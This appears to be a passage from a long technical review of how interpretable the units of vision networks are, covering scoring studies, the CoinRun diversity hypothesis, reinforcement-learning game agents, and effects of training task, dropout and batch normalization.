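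Differences in the share of garbled units could produce the observed range. Suppose clear units score 0.90 on average and garbled ones 0.55. A network with 5% garbled units would average 0.88, while one with 25% would average 0.81. Someone who looked only at the clear units would see no difference between the two networks.

In the networks whose scores varied most, the units formed two groups, one of which scored only slightly above chance. But the researchers' examples from the four most variable networks all come from ResMLP and gMixer models, which have no convolutional filters and instead combine image patches through fully connected layers. In networks with low or medium variability, the scores had a single peak with a tail of lower values. A separate group of garbled units may therefore be uncommon in convolutional networks, even if the length of the tail still affects their average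 scores.

The averages also leave out units whose activation hardly changes across ImageNet's training images, because they have no behaviour to interpret. Such units made up more than 5% of the total in 22 of the networks. A design that produced many dead features, as AlexNet's first layer did, would not score lower because of them.

### Are accurate networks harder to interpret?

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. The plot in the 2024 paper gives a correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS (the text gives −0.5). In a linear fit, accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation between networks, and some accurate networks score well above the trend. The paper lists the networks that no other network in the study beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

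| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| A ResNet-34 | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| A ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.72% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.06% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. High accuracy evidently does not require a large loss of interpretability, at least up to this level. (The table shows a selection. Two other entries in the original list, 0.985 and 0.39, are probably misprints because they lie far outside the reported range.)

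The correlation also doesn't show that accuracy makes units harder to understand. The 835 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once, and they include more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50. Newer training methods could raise accuracy and, for unrelated reasons, make units less clear. Input resolution appears not to matter, since there was no trend with image size.

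Colin and colleagues reported in 2026 that interpretability and task performance were unrelated in six vision transformers. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the localizability of features was −0.48, which was not statistically significant, but with six networks only a very strong correlation would be. The result is compatible with the rank correlation of −0.59 in the earlier plot of 835 networks, and it is weak evidence that no relationship exists.

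Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and accuracy by training several architectures on the same images and comparing them at the same accuracy. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, took a similar approach to study explanations of a network's decisions. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved ten versions of each network as its accuracy improved.

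Göller and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap of the image regions that support a decision, while CRAFT splits a layer's activations into concepts and estimates how much each one matters. VGG16 had the most compact heatmaps but the least faithful concept explanations, since removing the concepts that CRAFT ranked as most important affected its predictions less than those of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. As accuracy rose, this effect grew in the other two networks but not in VGG16. The researchers did not measure whether people could understand single units, so an equivalent experiment on units would still be useful.

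### Depth and layer type

Interpretability also varies by layer. In the 835 networks, the average MIS started high, fell over roughly the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily through most of the rest, and fell again in the last tenth. The final fall matches the map of GoogLeNet, where the pictures become hard to read in layers 5a and 5b.

Zhou and colleagues found a simpler pattern with Network Dissection, in which later layers of AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet had more detectors for objects and scenes. Deep layers can represent more complex patterns, but the list of concepts exaggerates the difference in total detector counts between early and late layers, because it contains 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 11 colours and 47 textures. A layer that detected only colours and textures could have at most 58 unique detectors, however clear its units were.

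In the 2023 human study, a layer's position did not predict its score in most networks. The two exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on captioned images from the web, whose later layers scored higher than their early ones. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may help later layers at the expense of early ones. Each layer's score was based on few units, so a modest trend in the other networks would have been hard to see.

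The type of layer had a small but statistically significant effect on the MIS. Linear layers, which compute weighted sums without sliding a filter over the image, had the highest scores, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalization, and then layer normalization, which is common in transformers. The effect matters mainly because networks contain different mixtures of layer types, so part of the difference between two architectures' average scores may come from which layers the average includes.

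### Do wider layers have clearer units?

Superposition predicts that a layer with more units should mix fewer features. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by sorting layers into five groups by their width relative to other layers in the same network. The groups with wider layers had higher average interpretability scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.94.

This number makes the relationship look much stronger than it is. Averaging many layers within a group removes most of the differences between them, so even a weak trend can produce a correlation close to 1. The correlations for individual layers are in an appendix.

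| Property and layer type | Correlation of group averages | Correlation of individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth, batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth, layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Width, convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation across convolutional and linear layers. For batch normalization, the share is below 1%. Depth may explain part of even this small effect, because convolutional networks usually have wider layers towards the end. The worst, middle and best units all score higher in wider layers, which is consistent with a general benefit from width, but some other property that wide layers share could equally explain it.

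Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of width directly by widening AlexNet and training it again to recognise scenes. They increased its last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, and in a second version they also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but the widened layers had many more unique detectors. Increasing the last layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly raise the number of unique detectors.

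"Network Dissection" suggests that AlexNet may have reached a limit in its ability to separate concepts, or that detecting more concepts would not help it recognise scenes. Another possible explanation is that new units detect things missing from the fixed list of labels.

The widened networks also used global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, instead of the original AlexNet's fully connected layers. Fully connected layers can use the position of each activation, but global average pooling reduces each unit's activation map to its average. The class scores were computed directly from these averages, so a unit could contribute only the average strength of its pattern, wherever it appeared in the image. This might encourage units to detect whole objects, regardless of the network's width.

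The published comparison doesn't include a network with the new ending and the original 256 units, so we can't tell how much of the first increase came from width. Increasing the number of units from 768 to 2,048 without changing the ending made no significant difference.

The comparison of two ResNets in the human study also doesn't support a large effect of width. The wider ResNet-50 had no clear advantage over the ordinary one and ranked below it on MIS.

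### Why does GoogLeNet do so well?

Some explanations for GoogLeNet's first place look unlikely. The MIS ranking uses photographs, so it doesn't depend on GoogLeNet's synthetic pictures, which may have benefited from settings chosen for this network. The MIS also covers nearly all of the network, so the choice of units in the human study can't be the reason. GoogLeNet still stayed ahead of the other eight networks from the human study when the researchers computed the MIS with less extreme query images.

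Its low accuracy may be part of the explanation, given the general trend, but it isn't sufficient. Some of the 835 networks had even lower accuracy, and all of those had lower scores.

The rankings give little support to the more specific suggestion that GoogLeNet's parallel branches help because different kinds of features might develop in different branches and so mix less. ResNets without such branches come within 0.01 of GoogLeNet's MIS, while Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, later networks from the same family that also have branches, rank below it. Branches could still help, but they are neither necessary for a high MIS nor enough to match GoogLeNet. Global average pooling is not enough either, since GoogLeNet shares it with ResNet and many other networks that score lower.

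Another possibility is that GoogLeNet's features are more local. Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret in transformers where they fired in small, confined regions, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between locality and localizability across their six networks. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among the individual units of their nine networks. The two studies used different features and tests, so locality might matter in only one of these settings. Neither study tested locality as an explanation for GoogLeNet.

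The lead may also be partly an artefact of the test. Elimination raised people's scores by 6.4 percentage points more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32. That gap is more than half the range of MIS averages, which elimination can also raise. Nobody has published a baseline for GoogLeNet. Its margin over the best ResNets is less than one point, so even a small difference in baselines could change the ranking.

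To test the remaining explanations, researchers would need to use the same data and training method to train versions of GoogLeNet that differ in one respect, such as the branches or the final pooling. They would also need to train each version several times, since a gap of 0.01 could come from chance differences between runs.

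## Does more varied training data produce interpretable features?

Comparisons between architectures can't isolate the effect of training data, because the networks usually differ in other ways too. Video games with program-generated levels allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can vary the number of levels a network trains on and keep everything else the same. Jacob Hilton and colleagues did this with the game CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), and suggested that variety in the training data is what makes features interpretable.

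### A small network designed for study

In CoinRun, the player runs to the right through a level, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and wins by collecting a coin at the far end. A program arranges each level at random from a small stock of objects. Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network to play by trial and error over about 2 billion time steps. The network has no memory and receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time, so the game paints the player's speed into two small squares in the top left corner. The network outputs a choice among nine actions and a value, which is its estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay. After training, the network failed about 1 level in 200.

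The researchers modified an existing design to make the features easier to study. They removed shortcuts like those in ResNet, so all information has to pass through every layer, and changed the pooling to make gradients smoother. They also used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which seemed to help most. Features that detect objects were then concentrated in one layer, 2b, instead of being spread over several layers among less interpretable features.

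| Layer | Units | Pixels that affect one position | What the features seem to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 16 | 7 × 7 | Memorised arrangements of colours |
| 2a | 32 | 16 × 16 | Memorised arrangements of colours |
| 2b | 32 | 24 × 24 | Objects and parts of objects |
| 3a | 32 | 42 × 42 | Mixtures of objects, hard to decipher |
| 4a | 32 | Whole image | Mixtures of objects, hard to decipher |

(The pixel counts follow from the sizes of the filters and pooling steps, if the filters move one pixel at a time.)

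To find features in layer 2b, the researchers recorded its activations on a few thousand images from the game. They arranged these activations in a table with one row for each position in each image and one column for each unit. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, which gave them a short list of directions. These are the directions mentioned earlier, whose top-activating patches plainly showed objects such as coins and buzzsaws. Most of them were close to single units.

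The method worked even better on attributions, which measure how much each activation contributes to the value. If a lists the layer's activations and F computes the value from them, then

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The integral averages the slope of F as the activations grow from zero to their actual size. Suppose there is only one activation, equal to 3, and F is max(0, a − 1). The slope is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the attribution is 3 × 2/3, or 2, which is exactly how much the activation raises F. Using only the slope at the end would give 3.

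Coins usually had positive attributions, and enemies and buzzsaws negative ones. The network's mistakes also fitted these labels. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall raised the value from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network detected it as a coin.

### Blinding the network to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested two of the labels by editing the network. To remove a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

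P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the player had collided with when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
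| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. This is much stronger evidence for the label than a set of similar-looking patches. But the network still avoided many buzzsaws. The edit increased failures by only about 39% as much as making buzzsaws invisible did, and repeated edits could not make the network much more than 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers' list of features did not include.

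The coin feature was also less pure than its top patches suggested. When the researchers looked for the strongest activation at each position separately, they found that the feature also responded to one of the speed squares in the top left corner when that square was white. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so later layers can use position to tell the two apart. In a game with a fixed screen layout, a unit can respond to unrelated things in different places with little downside.

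### The diversity hypothesis

Layer 2b detects where objects are, and the level generator randomises their positions. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules, so the earlier and later layers deal with little variety. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data are varied enough at that level.

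Their argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. When a network trains on a narrow set of examples, memorised details work just as well as general features, so training doesn't favour the general ones. They hold the "if" part less strictly, because variety isn't enough unless the feature is also relevant to the task. They still expect it to hold very often, since a lack of variety is usually what prevents a network from generalising.

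The match between layer 2b and the generator could simply be due to how much of the screen each unit covers. A position in layer 2b depends on a patch that is probably about the size of one object and some of its surroundings, while a position in layer 4a depends on the whole screen. Units whose input covers one object at a time might be easier to interpret, whatever the generator randomises. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed to change the variety of the levels without changing the architecture.

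### From 100 levels to 100,000

They trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then independently scored eight features from each network without seeing how many levels it had trained on. They judged each feature on whether it focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed (run 1, run 2) | Run 1, rater 1 | Run 1, rater 2 | Run 2, rater 1 | Run 2, rater 2 | Average of the four |
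|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% | 84% |

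The last five columns give the share of features judged interpretable. (Eight yes-or-no answers could not produce a figure such as 52.5%. All the figures are multiples of 1/80, so each probably combines many judgements or uses a graded scale.)

The raters sometimes disagreed widely. For the first network trained on 100 levels, one rater's figure was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. Even so, every figure for 10,000 levels or more is higher than every figure for 1,000 or fewer, though the smallest gap between the two groups is only 1.25 percentage points. All the networks had the same architecture, so patch size can't explain the increase.

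Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose from about 63% to 74%, but the average interpretability score fell from 20% to 14%. Nearly all the improvement in interpretability scores came between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Perhaps a network that still fails a quarter of new levels relies mostly on memorised details, and general features replace them only when there are too many levels to memorise. This is only a guess, because there were just two networks for each number of training levels and the ratings were noisy.

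Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring was subjective and noisy. They noted that raters could partly guess the number of levels, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a smoother graph of the value. They also acknowledged that they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate it. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

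Another problem with the scoring rule is that raters marked a feature down if it gave importance to background objects, because those should not matter in the game. But a unit that reliably detects one background object is still interpretable. The scores therefore partly measure whether the network relies on objects that matter in the game, so they would tend to correlate with success on new levels even if the features were equally easy to name.

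### Why were the synthetic pictures only clouds of colour?

Feature visualization of layer 2b produced the clouds of colour described earlier, and only the first layer gave pictures comparable to those from a network trained on photographs. Neither adjusting the visualization method nor retraining the network noticeably improved the pictures. The researchers changed the amount of random shifting, penalised extreme colours and tried maximising other quantities. They also retrained the network with randomly generated drawings for the game's objects, with noise added to the images and, briefly, with adversarial training.

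"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that feature visualizations of a CoinRun model are garbled because the model relies on shortcuts based on a few pixels. Such shortcuts are enough because CoinRun requires little visual skill. In top-activating patches, the pixel pattern always appears together with its object, but gradient ascent can produce the pattern without drawing the object. The attributions are consistent with this explanation, since in one example ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total.

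Two results complicate the hypothesis. Layer 2b works at a level where the game is varied, yet one method of interpreting it still failed, apparently because the game lacks variety at the lower level of colours and shapes. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers. When they added variety at the lower level, it did not help, and they concluded that the hypothesis may need to measure variety relative to what the task requires. If the network can win without using the details of the new drawings, training on them would not push it to learn better visual features.

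### The coin that never moved

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, though its surroundings vary a little. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco reported in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that when the coin can be anywhere in the level, a trained player usually runs past it and continues to the end. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same.

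When the researchers repeated the factorization on images from the modified game, coins appeared in several features, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Hilton pointed out in a comment that the modified game was based on a slightly different version of CoinRun, and that the researchers had looked for new directions instead of following the original coin direction into the new levels. The original direction may have survived without being among the most important ones. He added that top-activating patches can make a feature seem narrower than it is, because a feature whose top patches all showed buzzsaws often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

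If the finding holds, it supports a more specific version of the "only if" claim. The layouts were varied enough for a feature that detects coins at the end of a level, but nothing in training required a feature that detects coins anywhere. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a modest change in training altered the behaviour, and players trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect it wherever it was. That experiment measured only behaviour, so whether the coin feature also became cleaner is unknown.

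### Varied levels without readable features

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on CoinRun for a different task, predicting the reward from two successive images. The reward was 10 if the player had just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The data came from nearly 10,000 games. The two main networks had errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on test data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

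If the hypothesis is right, networks trained on varied levels that get good test results should have interpretable features. But when Filan used gradient ascent to find images with a high predicted reward, the results looked mostly like random pixels. The networks also predicted high rewards for pure noise, with averages between 7 and 71 depending on the network and the type of noise. Filan then edited 16 pairs of images in which the player reached the coin. Moving the player and coin to the left reduced the average prediction from 9.7 to 6.0 in one network and 7.6 in the other. Placing the coin above the player, so that the player jumped up to it, reduced the predictions to 0.15 and 0.3.

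Filan also trained linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a layer's activations, to find the distance between player and coin, but they could not recover it accurately. The networks apparently recognised the player and coin together in the arrangement they had seen in training. They were not relying on a cue as simple as the coin's colour, because removing the coin or painting the background in its colours did not seem to fool them.

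These results count against the "if" part of the hypothesis, but not decisively. Gradient ascent had already failed on CoinRun networks that did have readable features, and a probe for distance could miss a unit that detects coins. The task was also much narrower. Fewer than 1% of the image pairs had a reward, and a network can identify those pairs without learning to recognise enemies or buzzsaws that the player has to avoid.

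### Evidence from other games

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment that varied the number of training levels, in CoinRun or any other game. Later studies mostly examine only one kind of network, trained on varied levels, so they can show whether interpretable features exist but not whether variety caused them.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers. It was trained on 100,000 random mazes to reach a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 units out of 128 that tracked the cheese, even when they moved it outside that area. They replaced these units' activations with those from another maze, then checked which move the network preferred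 at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations also often drew the player to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that the researchers had not found everything that tracks it. So a clean cheese feature can develop when the cheese's position varies only within a small area during training. The count of 11 doesn't tell us how many other units are interpretable.

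In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made a more complete count for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They inspected all 96 units that carry the network's memory from one step to the next, labelled 75, and could find no pattern in the other 21. Most of the labelled units showed where a box or the player would move later. Erasing the stored values of the 59 units that represent routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37, which include all the unlabelled ones, reduced it by 10.5%. A simpler, automatic labelling method supported the results in four more networks.

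Planned routes are more abstract than the objects in CoinRun's layer 2b. This fits the diversity hypothesis, because a new layout requires a new route. But the task itself could explain it equally well, because a player can't solve Sokoban without planning.

The evidence from the treasure-hunting game Heist is less favourable. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network modelled on Hilton's and trained on unlimited random levels. Some units in its first layer detected particular keys or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. But in the later convolutional layers, the three keys and the gem all activated the same units, and differed mainly in how strongly they did so. Sparse autoencoders, which search for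 a larger set of directions with few active at once, did not separate the objects either.

Varied levels had therefore not given these layers a separate unit for each object. But the units weren't necessarily garbled. Strongly negative activations marked areas the player still needed to visit, and they moved towards zero as the player collected the objects there. A unit that marks areas with something left to do is interpretable once somebody has thought of that description. The order of the keys never changed in training, so the network may have had little need for units that distinguish between them. The thesis could not compare this result with training on the usual 200 to 500 levels, because the small network did not learn to play well when trained on so few.

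Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game with a few fixed mazes, is one check on the "only if" part. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to small networks that play the game and found some interpretable features, though fewer than he expected from similar work on language models. Many of the autoencoders' features were dead, meaning they never activated. Fixed mazes evidently don't rule out interpretable features, but the positions of the ghosts and the remaining food still vary a great deal during play.

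### Small image collections and random labels

Evidence from image classifiers is even more indirect. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on a narrow subject, handwritten digits, and found a unit for round strokes. But people write digits in many ways, so a feature for a kind of stroke is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

In another part of his thesis, Filan and his co-workers tested whether a single synthetic image could strongly activate a group of units that tend to be active together. They scored each group against random groups from the same layer, where a score above 1 means the group responded more strongly. The average was about 0.93 for small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, 1.33 to 1.38 for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and about 1.06 for a VGG network trained on ImageNet. The scores don't rise steadily with the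 variety of the images. But the architectures also differed, and a group of units can respond to one image without any of the units being easy to interpret.

Larger collections also brought no clear benefit in the forced-choice experiment of 2023. This need not contradict the CoinRun result, because scores there stopped rising after 30,000 levels, and ImageNet may already be varied enough for the kinds of features the test measures. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* reports that robot-control networks that combine images with language memorise more after fine-tuning on small datasets and learn more general features after fine-tuning on larger ones. Those networks are very different from the convolutional ones here, and a memorised feature can still be interpretable.

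Training on random labels would test more sharply whether varied images are enough to produce interpretable features. A large network can still learn a photograph collection with shuffled labels, but only by memorising it. The images are as varied as before, but there is no longer a reason to learn general features. The units should stay interpretable if varied images are enough, but become garbled if the effect depends on generalising. No published study seems to have measured the interpretability of units in such networks.

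### Variety, generalisation or the task?

In the CoinRun experiment, the game and its reward were the same with 100 levels as with 100,000, so the demands of the task alone can't explain the results. Variety alone isn't a sufficient explanation either, since randomly generated drawings did not improve the pictures. If Filan's networks are a fair example, a network can also perform well on test data without having readable features.

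A combination of the three fits the evidence better. With 100 levels, a player can win by memorising them, so it has little need to recognise buzzsaws. With 100,000, memorising no longer works, and detecting buzzsaws becomes the easiest way to survive. On this account, variety matters when it stops a shortcut from working. Redrawing the objects would not help if the network could adapt its old shortcuts to the new drawings, and it would learn a general coin feature only if the coin moved. However, much of the support comes from one experiment with subjective scores, and the account was proposed after the results it explains.

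Researchers could use existing networks to test whether varied training data produces interpretable features by defeating shortcuts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a series of networks trained on mazes with cheese in areas of different sizes, from a single square upwards. Networks trained with larger areas did better when the cheese could be anywhere. Mini and colleagues looked for cheese units mainly in the network trained with the 5-by-5 area. If the hypothesis is right, the network whose cheese never moved should have few or no such units, since it can win by going to the corner, and networks trained with larger areas should have more or purer ones. The mazes themselves are equally varied in every case, so the comparison would show whether variety has to affect the feature in question.

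## How do the training task, the training settings and the random seed matter?

The Sokoban network's route units may result more from the demands of the puzzle than from the variety of its levels. Training one architecture on several tasks is a more direct test of the task's effect. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNets trained in more than a dozen ways, using Network Dissection to count the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, conv5. They also varied the training settings and the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

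### Scenes, objects and tasks without labels

Among the AlexNets, the one trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene had the most unique detectors, more than one trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Scene training also produced more unique detectors than object training in the other architectures. Zhou and colleagues point out that a scene contains several objects. A network can recognise a bedroom by detecting a bed, although nobody labelled the beds.

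A later experiment supports this explanation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off single units in an AlexNet trained on scenes (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*). Switching off the bed detector lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%.

Network Dissection may exaggerate the advantage of scene training, because it counts all dog detectors as one and ImageNet has many dog classes. When Zhou and colleagues continued training a scene network on ImageNet, several of its units turned into dog detectors and the number of unique object detectors slowly fell, though the units had not necessarily become harder to understand.

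The comparison also included twelve networks trained on self-supervised tasks, in which the correct answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. Eleven were AlexNets or close relatives, and one was a VGG.

| Task | What the network had to do | Detectors in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scene labels | Name the kind of scene | The greatest variety, including many objects |
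| Sound | Predict the sounds that accompany a video frame | Mostly textures, some objects and parts |
| Puzzle | Put the pieces of an image back in place | Mostly textures, some objects and parts |
| Tracking | Match patches followed through a video | Mostly textures |
| Colorization | Add colour to grey photographs | Mostly textures, almost no colours |

Self-supervised training produced many texture detectors but few object detectors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. For example, recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds, while recognising textures may be enough to colour a photograph. They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to caption photographs, and it developed many object detectors. Networks can therefore develop object detectors without class labels, as long as the task requires them to distinguish objects.

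The colorization network doesn't fit the principle neatly. Its task is to predict colour, but it receives only grey images, so it has no colours to detect and must infer them from other clues, such as the texture of grass. Its lack of colour detectors therefore shows that features depend on what is in the input as well as on what the task requires.

### Six vision transformers

The features of the self-supervised networks of 2017 also worked much worse for other classification tasks than those of networks trained with labels. The self-supervised networks might therefore have lacked object detectors because their training methods were weak. By 2026 this was no longer a good explanation, because networks trained without class labels had overtaken those trained with them on many tasks.

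Colin and colleagues compared four foundation models with two vision transformers trained on labelled images. Foundation models are networks trained on very large, broad collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four are about the same size as ViT-B, the larger of the two networks trained on labelled images.

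| Network | Training | Localizability | Localizability, second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

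ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on every measure, but the size of its lead is less certain. On localizability, it led the best foundation model by 6.3 points with the original heatmaps, but by only 1.4 points when the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method. ViT-S fell behind both CLIP and DINOv3 with the second method.

Performance on tasks other than ImageNet classification did not predict the differences either. Localizability had a rank correlation of −0.54 with accuracy at dividing an image into labelled regions, and 0.12 with accuracy at judging which patches belong to the same object. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the evidence is again weak because there were only six networks.

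Two other properties were better predictors. The first was the locality of the features, which had a rank correlation of 0.99 with plausibility and, as noted earlier, 0.91 with localizability. The scoring of clicks is unlikely to have produced the correlation with localizability, because it makes high scores harder to reach for features that fire in small spots. The second was coarse semantic alignment, which is the agreement between a network and people about similarities across broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlation with localizability was 0.84 on one collection of human judgements and 0.71 on another, though the latter was not significant. Agreement about finer distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, was not predictive.

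Colin and colleagues tested many properties on only six networks, so some of these correlations could be due to chance. But DINOv3 offers some further support for locality. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. An experiment that changed only this part of the training would be stronger evidence.

It is unclear how much of this applies to convolutional networks. A transformer can combine information from the whole image in every layer, while a convolutional unit responds to a limited patch, so locality is partly built into the architecture. The general advantage of labels matches the AlexNet results, but captions may have a different effect. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues computed the average machine interpretability score (MIS) of each of the nine networks from the 2023 forced-choice experiment. The transformer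 trained on captioned web images had the lowest score, but the ResNet-50 trained on such images scored higher than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Dropout in different layers

Training settings can change a network's units even when the task and images stay the same. For example, removing dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers reduced the number of object detectors in the network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied dropout to the convolutional layer conv5, switching off a random half of its units at each training step. The number of interpretable units in the layer fell sharply, and accuracy fell by 2%. After training, they also switched off one unit at a time and recorded the largest loss of accuracy in any one class. These losses were much smaller than in the ordinary network, which suggests that information about each class had spread across many units.

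This is what Marshall and Kirchner's coding explanation predicts. However, switching off single conv4 units did more damage than before, perhaps because the network compensated for the unreliable layer by keeping more specialised units in the layer below. Dropout therefore seems to make units less interpretable in the layer where it acts, but it can make them more interpretable in other layers.

### Does batch normalization rotate the features?

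Batch normalization keeps activations in a convenient range during training. As *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) explains, it uses a mean and a standard deviation calculated separately for each feature, which in a convolutional layer means each unit. If x is a unit's value before the activation function, the normalized value is

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

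Here μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and γ and β are numbers the network learns.

When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. They conjectured that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate a layer's axes during training. Features would then lie at arbitrary angles to the units, much as they did when the researchers rotated conv5 themselves.

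Taken literally, whitening gives all units the same variance and also removes the correlations between them. Batch normalization equalizes the variances but leaves the correlations, so two units that always fire together will still do so afterwards. The conjecture could hold in a weaker form, in which equal scales reduce the disadvantage of rotations without eliminating it.

Later rotation experiments give some evidence against it. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization throughout. Its units still matched concepts better than rotated directions did. Rotation made no such difference in two networks with no activation function at the layer tested, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. These networks also had far fewer units that matched a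 concept. The activation function therefore appears to keep features aligned with units even when a network uses batch normalization.

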